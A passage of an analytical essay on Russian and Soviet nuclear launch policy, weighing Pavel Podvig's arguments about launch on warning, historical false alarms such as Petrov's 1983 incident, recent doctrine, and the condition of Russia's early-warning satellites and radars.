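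American experience supports this last point. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused displays at several US command posts to show large numbers of incoming missiles. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, had direct data from satellites and radars that showed no attack, but they still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Three days later the fault returned and they did the same. By contrast, Soviet officers recognised a false satellite alarm in 1983 and a mistaken alert order in the 1970s. All these cases come from the early stages of the process, where officers could compare sources or ask whether an attack made sense. An operator in a sealed mountain would have much less information, so Podvig has a good case that human judgement is worth more at the start.

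An officer's judgement could still matter at the end. Suppose that leaders give the preliminary command because of a false alarm, and that an accidental explosion and a communications failure follow. An automatic system might treat the conditions as met and launch, while an officer could wait for further explosions or try another radio channel. Podvig treated this as a real safeguard in 2025, when he wrote that, without the automatic mode, somebody would have to weigh up the whole situation before ordering a launch. That is compatible with the view that judgement is worth almost nothing at the end only if the officers' instructions leave them almost no discretion, and he says it is unknown whether they do.

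Normally the leaders would give the preliminary command only after the early-warning system had detected an attack, so a reserve post would hold its authority only briefly, until it was clear whether explosions would follow. Podvig presumes that under the 1980s proposal they would have given it at the start of a crisis. The system could then have stayed armed for days or weeks without anyone making a further decision. The preliminary command would have become a conditional launch order, and a low threshold for giving it would have been much harder to defend.

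Podvig's argument works best for a sudden, massive attack, in which an operator would have little to decide. In a long crisis, the early and late steps are harder to separate, because the preliminary command is more dangerous if no one has to act after it.

His concern about the early steps also depends on what Russia requires before it launches. If its leaders wait for nuclear explosions, a mistaken assessment of the warning data can lead to a preliminary command but should not to a launch. If they are willing to launch on the warning data alone, the same mistake could start a nuclear war.

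## Would Russia launch on warning of an attack?

Russian has separate terms for three responses to a missile attack, which differ in when the leaders order the launch. In a *vstrechnyy udar* (launch on warning), they order it based on sensor data alone, before any warhead has exploded. In an *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* (launch from under attack), they wait for the first explosions to confirm the attack, then launch while other warheads are still on their way. In an *otvetnyy udar* (retaliation after ride-out), they wait out the whole attack, then strike back with the surviving weapons.

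Many writers use *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* to mean launch on warning, and Podvig seems to have done so once. In the Russian summary of *The Operational Status of the Russian Space Based Early Warning System* (1994), he wrote that both Russia and the United States had based deterrence on *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*. The 2001 book also treated launch on warning as a main Soviet option.

The correction came from Khromov's handwritten notes on the book, two of which Podvig published in 2019. In one, Khromov defines *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* as a strike launched after some attacking warheads have hit their targets, because these hits finally establish that the attack is real. In the other, he writes that leaders use the minutes between detection and impact to decide on a response and prepare the forces, but can issue the order "only after first nuclear explosions" on their territory.

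Podvig was slow to adopt this view in print. He interviewed Khromov in October 2002 but still wrote of a Russian launch-on-warning posture in a November 2004 memo. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006), he argued that Russia could not rely on launch on warning in peacetime but seemed to have the option in a crisis. He called this "most certainly the primary mission" of the early-warning system.

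### Why the Soviet Union chose to wait

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union had about 1,000 light UR-100 missiles and 200 heavy R-36s in poorly protected silos. Few would have survived an attack, and Podvig thinks the military's main option was to strike first. *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021) describes the dispute over what to build next, which became known as the "small civil war". The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, and the missile designer Vladimir Chelomey argued that large numbers of simple missiles were enough as long as a pre-emptive strike remained possible. Their opponents wanted hardened silos and a strategy of retaliation. They included Leonid Smirnov, head of the Military-Industrial Commission, and were backed by Dmitry Ustinov, a secretary of the Communist Party's Central Committee. After more than a year of study, a commission under the scientist Mstislav Keldysh recommended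 riding out an attack and then retaliating. The Defence Council, the top leadership's body for military policy, confirmed the choice in July 1969.

It isn't clear whether anyone proposed launch on warning during this review. Podvig wrote in 2021 that it "was not considered at all", and pointed out that the Soviet Union had no early-warning system in 1969. In his 2025 paper, he writes that planners considered the idea and rejected it. He cites no document for either version. Planners did not adopt launch on warning in either version. But planners who had studied it and turned it down would have been more likely to keep rejecting it after the radars and satellites arrived than planners who had never considered it.

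Waiting also made sense because Soviet planners expected enough missiles to survive. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough for a disarming strike. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, cites a 1978 US intelligence estimate that about 650 of the 1,400 Soviet silo-based missiles would survive a first strike. That estimate may have been too high, because about 40 percent of the silos were still soft in 1979 and, according to Russian sources, the hardest could withstand only about 1,500 pounds per square inch. Some American sources assumed 5,000 or even 25,000.

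But the Soviet strategy didn't need hundreds of surviving missiles, because a handful with up to ten warheads each could still do enormous damage. According to a note from about 1988 to 1990 that Podvig translated from Kataev's papers, mobile missiles could hit up to 80 targets in the United States after riding out an attack. Podvig suggests that this number might assume one surviving train, carrying three missiles with ten warheads each, and about 50 single-warhead road-mobile missiles. On that count, the planners were prepared to lose about four-fifths of the 267 mobile missiles in the force at the time.

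Geography gave the Soviet Union a further reason to wait. Podvig's 2006 paper compares how much warning each country would get, using calculated missile trajectories and the positions of the radars:

| | Russian attack on the United States | US attack on Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time of submarine-launched missiles | About 25 minutes | About 15 minutes or less |
| Confirmation by both satellites and radars | 20 to 25 minutes before impact in most cases | 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or even 10 |

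The difference arises because American submarines can fire from waters close to Russia, and Russian radars stand much closer to the targets they protect than American radars do, so they detect missiles later in flight. In some scenarios, no Russian source would detect an attack until about 20 minutes before impact. In the same position, the United States would usually have confirmation from two sources by then.

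Suppose radars confirm a satellite alarm ten minutes before the first impact. Every step from validating the warning to firing the missiles would have to fit into those ten minutes. Leaders could gain a few minutes by acting on one type of sensor alone, but they would lose the check against a fault in that sensor.

Podvig has drawn different conclusions from these constraints. In 1994 he wrote that the time was short but in theory long enough to pass the codes and launch vulnerable missiles. In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022) he said that geography made launch on warning "very much impossible". In 2025 he wrote that the Soviet system technically allowed it, but that it would have been extremely risky. The 2025 view fits the timeline best. Ten minutes is very little time for such a decision, but a leader who already expected an attack could decide that quickly.

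### The move to launch from under attack

By the early 1980s, American missiles were becoming accurate enough to undermine the Soviet plan to ride out an attack. The Soviet Union responded by preparing to launch earlier, though still after the first explosions. Even a well-coordinated attack can't hit every target at the same moment, so many silos would have a few minutes after the first explosion elsewhere before warheads reached them. Silo-based missiles suit this plan because a launch order can reach them over cables almost immediately, and those deployed in the 1980s were kept on duty with their gyroscopes already spinning. Mobile missiles on patrol are harder to reach and slower to fire.

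The missiles also had to work during a nuclear attack. Engineers hardened everything from the electronics to the missile body so that a missile could take off even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. The heavy R-36M2 got a black coating that apparently helped it fly through a nuclear cloud. According to Khromov, this programme cost as much as the hardened silos of the early 1970s. The Soviet Union decided to develop the R-36M2 in 1983 and first deployed it in 1988.

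According to Kataev's note on mobile missiles, silo-based missiles would cover about 70 percent of the Rocket Forces' targets in an *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*. Mobile missiles could carry out 90 percent of the force's tasks after the force had ridden out an attack. The note mentions neither launch on warning nor a first strike, and Podvig takes this omission as confirmation that Soviet planning included neither.

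The document supports Podvig if *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* means what Khromov said it meant, but it describes launch on warning if the term is used as many other writers use it. The archive therefore can't confirm Khromov's account unless one already accepts his definition.

Much of the case against a Soviet launch-on-warning posture depends on one witness, Khromov. He was well informed, but he worked for the Military-Industrial Commission, whose head had argued for retaliation in the 1960s, so he may have described the policy as its supporters understood it. The case is also supported by Yarynich, the retired missile officer, whom Podvig cites on the need to confirm an attack before launching. The hardening programme is physical evidence for it, because a missile built to fly through nuclear explosions is most useful to a country that expects to launch after they have begun. But a country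 planning to launch on warning might also harden its missiles in case its order came late.

### What happened in the false alarms

The most famous Soviet false alarm occurred on the night of 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the early-warning satellites. The satellite system had formally entered service only nine months earlier. Its computer reported one American missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more, enough to produce a "missile attack" warning. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite images showed no missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false. He reasoned that an attack without warning was unlikely, that a real one would involve more than a few missiles, and that the new system was not yet reliable. Investigators reportedly found that the software had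 misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Podvig praises Petrov's decision but doubts the popular claim that it prevented a nuclear war. The alarm had apparently gone up the whole chain automatically, and three more command centres sat above Petrov's, ending with the General Staff. Podvig wrote in 2022 that one of them would certainly have recognised the alarm as false, but in 2025 he said only that this was likely. Even if they had all believed it, he argues, they would have issued at most the preliminary command, because no explosions would have followed.

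This last argument relies on the rule about waiting for explosions, so the 1983 alarm can't also be evidence for the rule. The process stopped that time long before anyone had to apply the rule.

On 13 January 1978, a false alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. A senior party official was visiting a radar site in the Far East, and the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode to demonstrate the system, without telling headquarters. The computer showed a missile attack from China. The early-warning army called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, operators were using an American missile's trajectory for calibration, and the system processed it as if it were real. Neither mistake set off the launch procedure.

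The seven minutes are evidence against an intention to launch on warning, because a country with that intention could hardly have left its leaders out of the process until then. But the General Staff doesn't seem to have sought even a preliminary command, although the explosion rule would have allowed one. Perhaps the officers didn't believe the data. According to Podvig, operators knew that the early-warning system was unreliable and treated its alarms accordingly. On this reading, the restraint came partly from low confidence in the equipment, and better equipment could weaken that restraint.

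Russia's best-known alarm happened on 25 January 1995, when Norway launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya to study the upper atmosphere. The rocket was much larger than earlier ones from the site and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, in view of the Russian radar near Olenegorsk. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. The news agency Interfax reported that Russian missile defences had shot the rocket down, then withdrew the story about an hour later. There were no missile defences in the region.

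The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his Cheget during the incident. Podvig doubts it. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that the terminals were active that day, and there is some evidence that officers demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the day after the launch. If so, he may not have been told of the incident in time, though many accounts treat it as the closest a Russian president has come to a nuclear decision. No account suggests that he gave a preliminary command.

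In the mid-1970s, a mistaken alert order went out, and only one of about thirty command centres obeyed it. In 2025 Podvig distinguished this order from the preliminary command that the leaders give, but in September 2026 he called it an erroneous preliminary command. The 2025 description is the better one to follow because he was deliberately separating the two meanings of the term. The difference matters because if the faulty order had been a preliminary command in Podvig's sense, a machine would have connected the launch links without the leaders' consent, and the main peacetime safeguard would have failed.

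### Has Russia changed the rule?

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, gives the clearest opposing account. In *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015), he wrote that both Russia and the United States still had plans to launch on warning of a massive nuclear attack. Satellites detect where missiles have taken off and roughly how many there are. Radars then calculate where the warheads are heading, and the leadership can decide to launch before any of them land. Dvorkin thought no sensible leader would launch on warning of just one or a few missiles. But he considered the option so dangerous in a crisis that he urged both presidents to give it up and stop practising it.

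His article first appeared in Russian, so the translation might hide the same confusion over terms. Still, he describes a decision made on radar data before impact, which contradicts Khromov's rule whatever the decision is called. Like Podvig, he cites no operating instructions, but he is a former officer writing about Russia in 2015, whereas Khromov's notes describe the Soviet Union.

Official statements since then are closer to Dvorkin's view. In 2019 Podvig discussed an interview in which Putin said that attackers "will simply perish". Podvig admitted that the scenario Putin described looked like launch on warning, but took it "with a pinch of salt". Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allows for nuclear use if Russia receives "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" against it or its allies. In 2024 Russia widened this condition to cover a massive launch of air and space weapons,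 including aircraft and cruise missiles. The text doesn't specify that the attack must be nuclear.

Podvig accepts that this wording clearly allows for launch on warning and that Russia has the technical capability to do it. But he argues that the declarations may serve to make an attacker less certain of the outcome, without making launch on warning the preferred option. Similarly, a 1996 US planning document stated that the United States did not rely on launch on warning, but that the ability to do so complicated Russian calculations and strengthened deterrence. Soviet declarations were also a poor guide to procedure, since Moscow never tried to explain to Washington its plan for delayed retaliation.

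This reply's weakness is that it could explain away almost any public statement. Doctrine permits leaders to act but doesn't tell a duty officer what to wait for, so the texts can't prove that the procedure has changed. But the Russian government now openly reserves an option that, in Podvig's account, the Soviet government had rejected, and this removes one reason for assuming that the procedure is still the same.

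Russia may also have more reason to launch early than it used to. Kaushal and Dolzikova (2025) argue in *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine* that Russian fears of an American strike against its nuclear forces became especially acute after 2017. They add that states with such fears tend to adopt launch on warning, although China has long been an exception. This is a problem for Podvig's argument that the key factors are unchanged. Geography has not changed, but the Soviet choice also depended on confidence that enough missiles would survive. Moscow kept to its rule of waiting when this confidence fell in the 1980s, but that is only one precedent, and Soviet leaders had years to adjust.

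### Satellites and radars

Russia's early-warning satellites may be in poor condition. The previous generation had stopped working by early 2015, and for some years Russia had none in orbit. The replacement system, Tundra, is supposed to have ten satellites. Four were working in January 2024, and in *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system* (2025) Podvig counted three in March 2025. Three may have been enough to watch the launch areas of the northern hemisphere, but not very reliably.

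In December 2025 Podvig reported in *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025) that only one early-warning satellite, Cosmos-2552, might still be functioning. The others had stopped making the regular orbit corrections that he took as evidence that a satellite was working. Other satellite watchers questioned this within days. Jonathan McDowell noted that the four most recent satellites had largely kept their positions over the Earth. Scott Tilley found that all four had begun drifting west together around September 2025, which looked like a planned manoeuvre. He also picked up radio activity consistent with normal operation. In *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026) Podvig called these arguments "fairly convincing" and conceded that he might have "jumped the gun", though he still thought the orbits did not look healthy. He expected the picture to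 be clearer in a few months, but the *Blog archive* of RussianForces.org listed no further post on these satellites as of early December 2026. The number in service could therefore be from one to four, or none if Cosmos-2552 has failed too.

Podvig sees no cause for alarm, because Russia depends on its satellites less than the United States does. The years without any satellites partly support him, because a country that planned to launch on two independent kinds of warning could not have done so then. Russia might still have planned to launch on radar data alone, and Dvorkin argued in 2015 that the radars had the deciding role anyway. But this would be the most dangerous version of the policy, because it would allow the least time and provide no second source of warning. In November 1979 someone loaded training tapes of a massive Soviet attack into American warning computers, and officers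 recognised the mistake by checking the satellite data. Podvig thinks that if the tapes had affected both channels, the Americans might well have decided to launch.

Podvig also argued in his 2006 paper that repairing the Russian early-warning system could make an accident more likely. Operators who distrust their equipment question its alarms, and an upgrade may raise their confidence faster than it improves the equipment. Tundra satellites can apparently detect missiles against the background of the Earth, which older satellites could not, so a full set would give officers more reason to believe warnings, including false ones.

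The radar network is larger than the satellite fleet, but the condition of some radars is also uncertain. Ukrainian drones struck the site at Armavir in May 2024 and appear to have damaged both of its radars. In August 2026 Podvig still didn't know whether they were working again.
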